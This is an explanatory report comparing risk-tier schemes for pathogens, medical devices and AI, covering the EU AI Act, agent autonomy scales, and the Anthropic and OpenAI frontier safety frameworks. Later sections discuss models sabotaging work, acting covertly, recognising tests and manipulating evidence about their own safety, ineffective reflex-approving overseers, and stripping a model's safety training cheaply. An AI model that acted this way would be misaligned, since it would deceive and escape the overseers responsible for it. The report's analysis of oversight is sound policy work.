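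### US reform in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The early results were poor. Reason (2025) reported that NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July, and that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, which included projects on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

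A full policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires a new independent body to review proposals that might turn into it. Investigators must state in writing whether their proposals meet either description. Those who deliberately answer falsely can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

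The policy also replaces a list of named pathogens with what the government calls a risk-based approach. A list is easy to check, but it misses any pathogen nobody has thought to add. The new definition describes outcomes, so it can cover an unfamiliar organism. But it depends on whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers may reasonably disagree about that. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

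The government gave agencies until mid-October to establish the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research must stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The Select Agent Regulations remain unchanged, and the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all privately funded work. The government does not generally prohibit purely computational research, but the White House will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

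In a separate reform, NIH published draft biosafety rules in August 2026. The rules would cover unmodified human pathogens as well as genetically modified organisms, and would apply to all biomedical laboratory research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects NIH does not fund. The comment period closed on 19 October. NIH had planned to publish the final version in the autumn (NIH, 2026), but the rules take effect only six months after publication, so the old Guidelines still apply in December 2026.

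### Why WHO dropped fixed levels

Earlier editions of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* described both risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO concluded that this had led people to treat a pathogen's risk group as if it directly set the laboratory's biosafety level. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, WHO replaced the four levels with three sets of measures and told laboratories to choose among them by assessing the likelihood and consequences of an accident.

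*Core requirements* apply to every laboratory and include good working practices, trained staff and basic protective equipment. WHO expects them to be enough for most diagnostic work. If a laboratory's assessment shows that they leave too much risk, it adds *heightened control measures* and can choose the ones that address its particular problem. *Maximum containment measures*, which resemble BSL-4, are for the small amount of work that needs the strongest protection.

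If a laboratory's only unusual hazard is one procedure that creates aerosols, a rigid system of levels might still make it meet every BSL-3 requirement, including those for the building. Under WHO's approach, it might need only a biosafety cabinet, respirators and better training. The savings matter most in poorer countries, where a laboratory may be able to build a BSL-3 facility with foreign help but not maintain it. If the air filters break, that facility may be more dangerous than a simpler one in which everything works.

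The main objection to this flexibility is that different people will assess the same work differently. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, recommend a risk-based approach but acknowledge that it is difficult to apply because perceptions of risk and tolerance for it are inconsistent. Fixed levels also specify definite features, such as two sets of doors, that architects can build and inspectors can check.

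Garbuglia and colleagues come closest to defending fixed standards. They accept that the risk group should not determine the biosafety level, but they object that countries recommend different levels for the same dangerous pathogens and share no minimum requirements for buildings. They want more consistent standards and an independent international auditor. They also report that 32 of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. This is a serious problem for WHO's method, which needs such institutions because it relies on local judgement, although fixed levels wouldn't achieve much either where nobody enforces them.

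The US manual keeps the four levels but requires an assessment to choose between them. This compromise seems better than either extreme, because the levels give builders and inspectors a common standard and the assessment allows exceptions for work that doesn't fit. Anthropic later moved in a similar direction when it gave up detailed lists of safeguards for future models.

### What is known about laboratory infections

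Laboratory infections were common before modern biosafety rules. A 1949 survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, and by 1976 the count had reached 3,921. Recent totals are much lower. Blacksell and colleagues found reports of 309 infected people between 2000 and 2021, eight of whom died. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues counted 712 cases between 2000 and 2024. Three more years can hardly explain the difference, so the reviews probably differed in how they searched or what they counted.

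Neither total can include everyone infected in the largest recent incident. In 2019, expired disinfectant led to the release of *Brucella* bacteria in Lanzhou, China, and the city had reported 10,528 cases by November 2020. Reviews of laboratory infections generally count people infected at work, so they can leave out a much larger number infected elsewhere.

These totals also don't show how well each biosafety level works. Garbuglia and colleagues report that about 75% of pathogen escapes between 2000 and 2021 involved Risk Group 3 pathogens, 19% involved Group 2 and most of the rest involved Group 4. These percentages could come from as few as 16 escapes, and risk groups classify pathogens rather than laboratories. To compare biosafety levels, researchers would need to know how many people work at each level and for how long. Even the number of BSL-4 laboratories is uncertain, with published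 counts of 43, 69 and 110.

Reporting rules distort the comparison further. Under the current NIH Guidelines, BSL-2 laboratories must immediately report spills and accidents that lead to overt exposures, while BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must also report those that lead to potential exposures. Higher-level laboratories could therefore file more reports even if they were safer.

Many other accidents never reach a public record. Few countries require laboratories to report them, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* cites an anonymous survey that estimated roughly 1,000 possible incidents a year in Belgium alone. Most such incidents probably infect nobody. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) notes that in the US, CDC received 639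 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections. Nobody died or passed the infection on.

Individual cases show that a high biosafety level does not guarantee containment. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the virus escaped from BSL-3 laboratories in Singapore and China and from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. The Singapore case involved a West Nile virus sample that also contained the SARS virus, in a laboratory with poorly trained staff and bad records. In 2014, a BSL-3 laboratory at CDC contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake. In both the Singapore and CDC cases, staff couldn't match containment to the pathogen because they were wrong about what the sample contained.

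Buildings can also fail, as in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site in the UK and caused an outbreak. But Garbuglia and colleagues attribute 69% of the incidents reported between 2000 and 2021 to procedural errors. In experiments with fluorescent tracers, workers made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on their experience. A stricter biosafety level can limit the consequences of such errors but does not eliminate them.

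NIH's draft rules would improve the US data. Institutions would have to publish their incident reports, including many they would not have to send to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use those reports against them unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

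## Choosing whether to classify the model, its autonomy or its use

A medical device's class depends on what its maker says it is for, and a pathogen's risk group depends on how much harm it can do. Someone designing risk tiers for AI can copy either approach or sort systems by something else, such as the computing power used to train a model or how freely a system acts. The choice affects which systems get oversight and when it can start, because a developer knows some of these facts before training begins and others only after customers have used the product for months.

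### Six things a tier could track

The table compares six candidates. Broadly, the facts that are available earliest reveal the least about danger.

| What the tier tracks | When it becomes known | How reliable it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | High, since it is a count of operations | Better algorithms, tools, users |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | Moderate | Who uses the model and what defences they meet |
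| Estimated risk | After testing and a study of how harm could happen | Low at present | In principle, nothing |
| Autonomy | At the design stage, then from records of real use | High on paper, lower in practice | Harm from systems that only give advice |
| Access to tools | When someone sets up the system | High if the list of tools is fixed | Harm done through words alone |
| Field of use | When the maker or customer states a purpose | Easy to read, hard to enforce | Whatever else the system can do |

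Koessler and colleagues distinguish compute, capability and risk thresholds, which correspond to the first three rows. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, such as by capping how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A compute threshold is two steps removed from risk, which is what the regulator cares about. Compute is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and capability is a proxy for risk.

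Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as better security. They would base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, set with the help of risk thresholds.

A regulator derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold by tracing how a capability could lead to harm and finding the level at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Suppose a regulator will accept one additional serious attack on a hospital network per decade, and its analysts expect 50 criminal groups to each use a model for one attempt a year. That makes 500 attempts in ten years, so the model may raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 0.2 percentage points. The regulator would then look for the test score at which a model starts to give that much help.

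The figure of 50 groups is a guess, and if the true number is 500, the threshold is ten times too lenient. But leaving likelihood out also causes problems. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or if defences have improved. They can also allow much more risk from one capability than from another. Measuring the risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show the difference.

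Capability tests also have problems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that test questions can leak into a model's training data and that models eventually become too capable for a test to measure. It would still give tests for dangerous capabilities the most weight at the boundary below its top tier. Compute would only set a minimum tier, because better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of compute yields. This seems right. A large training run is a good reason to look closely at a model, but a small one is weak evidence that the model is harmless, even if the developer wasn't deliberately staying just under a limit.

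### The EU's two schemes

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by use and general-purpose models mainly by capability. For AI systems, it bans some practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU product laws, or it can have a listed use in one of eight areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

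The Act has a separate "systemic risk" category for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the model's size, data, training compute, autonomy and access to tools.

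| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object of classification | A system with an intended purpose | A model, whatever its purpose |
| Main test | A role in a regulated product, or a listed use | High-impact capabilities |
| Role of compute | None | Creates a presumption above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who can classify | The provider, under the supervision of national authorities | The law's presumption applies automatically, and the Commission can designate more models |
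| Start of duties | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products | August 2025 |

The systemic-risk category mostly follows the division of labour that Koessler and colleagues recommend. A compute threshold selects the models, but a provider can contest the result with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it will probably need to. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

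Classifying by training compute and classifying by use each catch systems that the other misses. A small program that ranks job applicants may take a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations to train, yet it is high-risk because it can unfairly deny people jobs. A very capable model is worth stealing as soon as training ends, even if it has no listed use yet.

### A model with no single intended use

The main objection to the device comparison is that general-purpose AI has no single intended use, so it can't be assigned a class based on intended use. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, gives the most detailed account of the underlying problem, although the article covers medical AI rather than general-purpose models.

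Kim argues that a system that classifies products by purpose mostly ignores how they work. The Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, shares a device category with a clamp that holds a patient's head still. Software that analyses snoring and software that assesses strokes in their first six hours are both in Class II. Of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices Kim counted, only 16 were in Class III. Kim thinks a device that depends on a machine-learning model should count as riskier by default, because the technology is new and hard to inspect.

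Kim also points out that AI can often do more than its stated purpose. One product checks brain scans and notifies a doctor if a patient may be having a stroke. Its maker sells it only for deciding which scans a doctor should read first. But to do that, the software has to recognise signs of stroke, so doctors who find it reliable may start to treat its alerts as diagnoses, a use that nobody tested. Doctors use ordinary devices in unapproved ways too, but they can often use a catheter's physical properties, such as its diameter and flow rate, to judge where else it would be safe, and they can't inspect a neural network in the same way.

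Classifying by intended use is harder for a chatbot that drafts a contract, explains a blood test and fixes a spreadsheet for the same person. A regulator that accepts "general assistant" as the intended use learns almost nothing about the risk, but counting every foreseeable use puts nearly every chatbot in the highest class.

The Commission's draft guidelines lean towards counting every foreseeable use. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This stops providers from avoiding the high-risk category by being vague, but it also encourages them to publish long lists of forbidden uses, which are weak evidence of what customers do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret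 the Act authoritatively.

One reply to the objection is to classify each deployment. A general-purpose model may have no intended use, but a hospital that uses it to decide which emergency patients to see first has a clear one. The Act already allows for this, because a company that changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk can take on the legal duties of a provider. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while those customers may not know the limitations.

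*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for banks that classifies each installation of an agent, including its model version, tools, passwords and responsible owner. An agent that can only read files in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts.

Classifying each agent separately can require a very large number of classifications. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform, and no committee could examine each agent. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose classifying the platform as well. Its owner would set a limit on autonomy and a list of permitted actions, enforce both in software, and let each agent's classification rely on them. This saves a lot of work, but if the autonomy limit fails, every classification that relies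 on it becomes invalid.

Classifying deployments also can't protect the model itself. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads a model that the developer has published, doesn't have to keep to the customer's stated purpose. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large downloadable model for less than $200 of computing.

The other answer is to classify the model by its most dangerous capability, much as biologists assign a pathogen to a risk group without considering its intended use. Toh and Jain apply this principle to AI. Under their scheme, a model's stated purpose can raise its tier but not lower it, so a model offered for education still goes into a higher tier if its capabilities warrant one.

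The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make the system more capable than the bare model. Testing only the bare model may therefore place it in too low a tier. Ranking a model by its most dangerous capability can also be too strict. If a model is expert in virology, a company that uses it to write birthday cards might face rules meant for a research institute.

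The two replies work best together. Laboratories already rank the pathogen and then choose containment for the particular work, and an AI regulator could rank the model and then classify each deployment. The model's rank would govern what the developer controls, such as the security of the weights, while the deployment's tier would govern what depends on the customer, such as who approves the agent's actions. The birthday-card company could then use a closely guarded model under light rules, provided that its customers couldn't access the model's knowledge of virology.

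### Five roles for the user

Autonomy scales describe how much a person does while an AI agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without involvement from its user, which can be another AI agent. Its five levels are named after the user's role. The paper illustrates the levels with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy, and the same model, tools and computer.

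| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission for an important action |
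| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' level names can confuse people who know other scales. At their consultant level, the person advises and the agent runs the project. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the "consultant" and helps only when asked. A law that mandated "consultant-level" autonomy would therefore require very different things depending on the scale.

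The scales also reflect different views of what causes autonomy. Morris and colleagues expect higher autonomy to become possible as models grow more capable. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice, since a developer can make a highly capable agent ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from access to tools. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision is highly autonomous but can do very little, while one with dozens of tools may have little autonomy because it must constantly stop for permission.

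Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by first giving it a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it succeeds, it is at Level 5. If it fails, testers repeat the tasks with a little more help each time, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches a required success rate. The help it needed determines its level. This would expose an agent that is supposed to ask permission but carries on when nobody answers. But the method also partly measures competence, because a clumsy agent designed to work alone would need a lot of help too.

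### How much weight autonomy should get

Of two equally capable agents, the one that acts without approval can do more damage because nobody stops its mistakes. Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 100 would cause harm, or about ten a day. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of these would let about one through, but without a reviewer the same model would carry out all ten. Uncorrected errors can also build on one another.

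The 2026 proposals all count autonomy but combine it with other factors in different ways. Toh and Jain rate a system on four axes (capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record) and assign it the highest tier it reaches on any of them. A system that works for long periods with authority to act outside its own software moves towards the top tier, even if its capability alone would put it in the middle tier.

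*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) starts with Feng and colleagues' scale. Levels 1 and 2 suggest low risk, Levels 3 and 4 suggest medium risk, and Level 5 always means high risk. The framework also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether people can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so that good scores elsewhere can't hide a serious danger. An average score is meant to separate low from medium risk, but under the rules as written it makes no difference, because a single 2 is already enough for medium.

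Letting one high score decide the tier is cautious, but it can fill the top tier with systems that have little in common. Hsu and colleagues compare an agent that reads files entirely on its own with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The reading agent is less dangerous if judged only by its available actions, because a wire transfer is hard to recall. ARC would put the reading agent in its highest tier for its autonomy, and probably the wire-transfer assistant too because the payment is irreversible. A bank with only a few expert reviewers would then have to work out for itself which to examine first.

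The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) has nearly the opposite weakness. It scores a system by how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A separate top tier, which the institute would prohibit for now, covers systems above certain compute limits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scores one for intelligence, and GPT-3, an early language model, scores one for generality. They share a tier although their dangers are quite different, and a narrow program that was very good at designing toxins could end up there too.

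### Supervisors who only click "approve"

A human supervisor reduces risk only by catching mistakes. In the example of the coding agent, a bored reviewer who catches one bad action in ten lets nine through each day, almost as many as would get through with no reviewer. Feng and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing companies' capability thresholds, that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses about the same risk as one that earns it entirely on its own.

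Hsu and colleagues therefore classify agents by what supervisors actually do. In their second-highest level of supervised work, T2, a person approves every important action. A bank can claim this level only if its records show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit the agent's proposals and sometimes reject them. It can also test reviewers by inserting wrong but harmless proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent moves to T3, even if the bank's settings still require a person to approve each action. T3 is the level for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they need it.

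Their scheme also allows that removing the supervisor may make an agent safer, so autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk at the top of the scale. An agent at T4, the highest level, acts without approval within fixed limits, and software must block any action outside them. If engineers have thoroughly tested how it stops and how it limits damage, it may be safer than a T3 agent that hands difficult cases to someone who isn't paying attention.

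The EU's draft guidelines are stricter, for a different reason. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose or the area where people use it. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A company's system therefore stays in the high-risk category whether its reviewer checks decisions carefully or just clicks "approve". By contrast, the international matrix for medical software places a product in a lower category if it only informs a decision.

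Hsu and colleagues' approach is fairer, but it needs records that don't exist when an agent is first used. A regulator could initially assume that the reviewers are inattentive and lower the tier once records show that they are attentive. The burden of proof would fall on the company, as it does on the maker of a new kind of medical device.

### One model in four deployments

Suppose a biotechnology company uses the same model in four ways. A *chatbot* answers employees' questions in text. A *coding assistant* proposes changes to the company's software, and a programmer reviews each one. An *unattended agent* has the same tools as the coding assistant but makes its changes overnight without approval. A *laboratory controller* turns a scientist's plan into instructions for a robot that handles liquids, and the scientist approves each run. This last use is realistic, since Chan and colleagues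 describe experiments in which scripts written by an AI model successfully directed such a robot.

In the grid below, capability means what the whole system can do with its tools, because the model is the same in every case. The tiers, from 1 to 4, are illustrative.

| | Produces text | Changes software | Runs laboratory equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | **Chatbot: Tier 1** | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
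| A person approves each important action | Tier 1 | **Coding assistant: Tier 2** | **Laboratory controller: Tier 3** |
| Nobody approves actions | Tier 2 | **Unattended agent: Tier 3** | Tier 4 |

A scheme based only on the model would put all four deployments in one tier, which would be too strict for the chatbot or too lenient for the laboratory controller. Sorting by tools alone would separate those two but would treat the coding assistant and the unattended agent alike, although only the coding assistant has a programmer checking its work.

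If the tier depended only on autonomy, the laboratory controller would share a tier with the coding assistant, since a person approves the actions of both. But a spill is irreversible, unlike most bad changes to software. The unattended agent would rank above both, even if it only renamed files. If the programmer started approving everything by reflex, the coding assistant should move to Tier 3 with the unattended agent.

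The EU's list of high-risk uses would sort the deployments differently again. Its eight areas don't include writing software or running experiments, so neither the coding assistant nor the laboratory controller would normally be high-risk under it, though the robot might qualify under product-safety law. The chatbot would become high-risk if the company started using it to screen job applicants. That makes sense if the aim is to protect applicants' rights, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the robot is.

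The grid also depends on the model being fairly harmless. If tests showed that the model could give someone serious help with a biological weapon, its advice could make the chatbot dangerous even though it has no tools and a person does all the work. An autonomy scale would still rank the chatbot lowest. Ranking the model like a pathogen corrects this by setting a minimum tier, perhaps Tier 3, for every deployment in which users could access that knowledge.

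A minimum tier would put both the chatbot and the laboratory controller in Tier 3, even though the controller could also carry out some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues report that a lack of hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier for people who get advice from AI, and a robot could remove part of that barrier. A system that can both give advice and do physical work is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these, so the controller belongs in Tier 4. Any scheme that takes the highest single score, as Toh and Jain's does, will miss such combinations unless its designers add a rule for them. A good risk estimate would account for them without a special rule, but nobody can yet produce one reliably.

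The grid doesn't account for users either. Chan and colleagues stress that biological risk also depends on people's expertise and intentions, their access to materials, and the safeguards around them. A company that rented its laboratory controller to strangers over the internet would be in the same cell as one that let only its own scientists use it, so a regulator would have to ask about access separately.

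## Deciding what oversight each tier requires and checking that it is in place

Putting the laboratory controller in Tier 4 has no effect until someone decides what the owner of a Tier 4 system must do. A regulator or developer can set a fixed list of controls for the tier, or it can require the developer to make a convincing case that the risk is acceptably low. Someone then has to check that the safeguards exist and are switched on, which was a weak point at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

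### Fixed controls and safety arguments

A fixed list for securing model weights might require hardware keys for every employee, two people's approval for any copy of the weights, and a cap on how much data can leave the servers. An inspector could check all of this without knowing much about AI. Under a standard of argument, the developer would have to show that a criminal gang couldn't steal the weights, but could choose how to protect them.

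Lists of required controls are easy to audit, and a developer can budget for them years ahead. But they change slowly, so a company can meet every requirement and still be unsafe because attackers have found new methods, or keep paying for a control that is no longer much use. A developer can adapt a safety argument to new threats, but the argument is hard for a reviewer to judge because the developer chooses the evidence, knows the system far better than the reviewer does, and usually wants to release the product.

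The FDA combines fixed requirements with case-by-case review. General controls apply to every device, and only the few riskiest need premarket approval, which is a sensible way to use scarce experts. Laboratories have also tried both methods, and WHO's 2020 biosafety manual replaced fixed levels with measures chosen by risk assessment.

A standard can also state an outcome and let the developer choose how to achieve it. Anthropic's ASL-3 requirements originally specified technical and operational measures, but the company rewrote them in October 2024 to state outcomes instead.

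### The ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards

Each of Anthropic's ASL standards consists of a deployment standard, which covers how customers and employees use a model, and a security standard, which covers theft of its weights. The table summarises the version Anthropic published in May 2025, along with some ASL-3 measures it described later.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Published model descriptions, an enforced usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection, rewards for people who report ways round the safeguards | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, such as classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) and vetting of users exempt from them |
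| Security | Stops most opportunistic attackers, through supplier reviews, physical security and secure design | Gives a high level of protection against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights |

Each capability threshold required only the safeguards that suited its danger. A model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both halves of ASL-3. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed only the security half, plus a safety argument about the risk that models would pursue unintended goals. So Anthropic was already combining fixed standards with arguments before it rewrote its policy in 2026.

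Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed. On 22 May 2025 it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached the weapons threshold. (It had narrowed the security half of ASL-3 eight days earlier.)

This rule resembles FDA's default for new devices, because in both cases uncertainty counts against the developer. Having specific safeguards ready also let Anthropic switch them on while it continued to study the model. If the policy had required only a convincing argument, the company would have had to write one about abilities it did not yet understand.

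### What version 3 requires

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only for present safeguards and replaces lists of future controls with safety arguments. It also separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the July 2026 text.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
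|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can stop states |
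| Could sabotage sensitive work that people rely on it to do | Publish what is known about the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and seek outside review | Strong arguments about state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

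Anthropic expects these arguments to get harder to make. At first, an argument about sabotage can rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. By the time models can automate research, they may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so developers would have to consider whether the models had manipulated it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a full-length example. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part is the most formal and rests on eight main claims. For instance, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed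 to notice is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally. If it did, which is the most dangerous case, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. Each supports at most "unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Two tests that each miss a misaligned model one time in five would both miss it only one time in 25 if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still one time in five if both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, since its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer has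 to look for such shared weaknesses, which a checklist will not reveal.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic says it separates its own plan from its industry recommendations because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever it could not keep risk acceptably low. It also now recommends, but no longer requires, security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, which its old policy required at its highest thresholds.

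Some stronger promises are conditional. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to adopt any much better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a comparable cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

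Williams and Freund worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and would have attracted much more attention than a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release. Other companies might copy the looser promises but not the new reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases very capable models.

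Williams and Freund defend the change by arguing that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its competitors, or formally kept it while using the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They think it was better for Anthropic to change the promise openly, and they note that the change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

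An honest policy is better than a promise that the company would break under pressure. But FDA would not excuse a pacemaker from clinical trials because a competitor was selling an untested one, since FDA can stop the competitor. Anthropic can't stop its competitors, so its strictest requirements will remain conditional unless governments impose them on everyone. Williams and Freund point out that, by its own logic, the company should be campaigning harder for such rules.

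### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models in three areas. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat.

| Area | High | Safeguards for High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
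| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Strong security, and protection against misuse before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or otherwise removes limits on their scale | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
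| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI gives examples of possible safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. For each release, staff write a report explaining how severe harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. An internal group of company leaders recommends whether to proceed, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI fixes the thresholds in advance, but the safeguards depend largely on the argument staff make for each release, much as in Anthropic's version 3.

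OpenAI also takes competitors into account, but it starts from the stricter position. It can relax a safeguard if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

A model rated Critical needs safeguards against severe harm during development as well as before release, because someone could steal it, or it could attack the company's own systems, before it has any customers. In this respect the rating is more like a biosafety level than a device class. Device classes mainly determine what a company must do to sell a product, while a laboratory needs containment as soon as it starts growing a pathogen. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until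 it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

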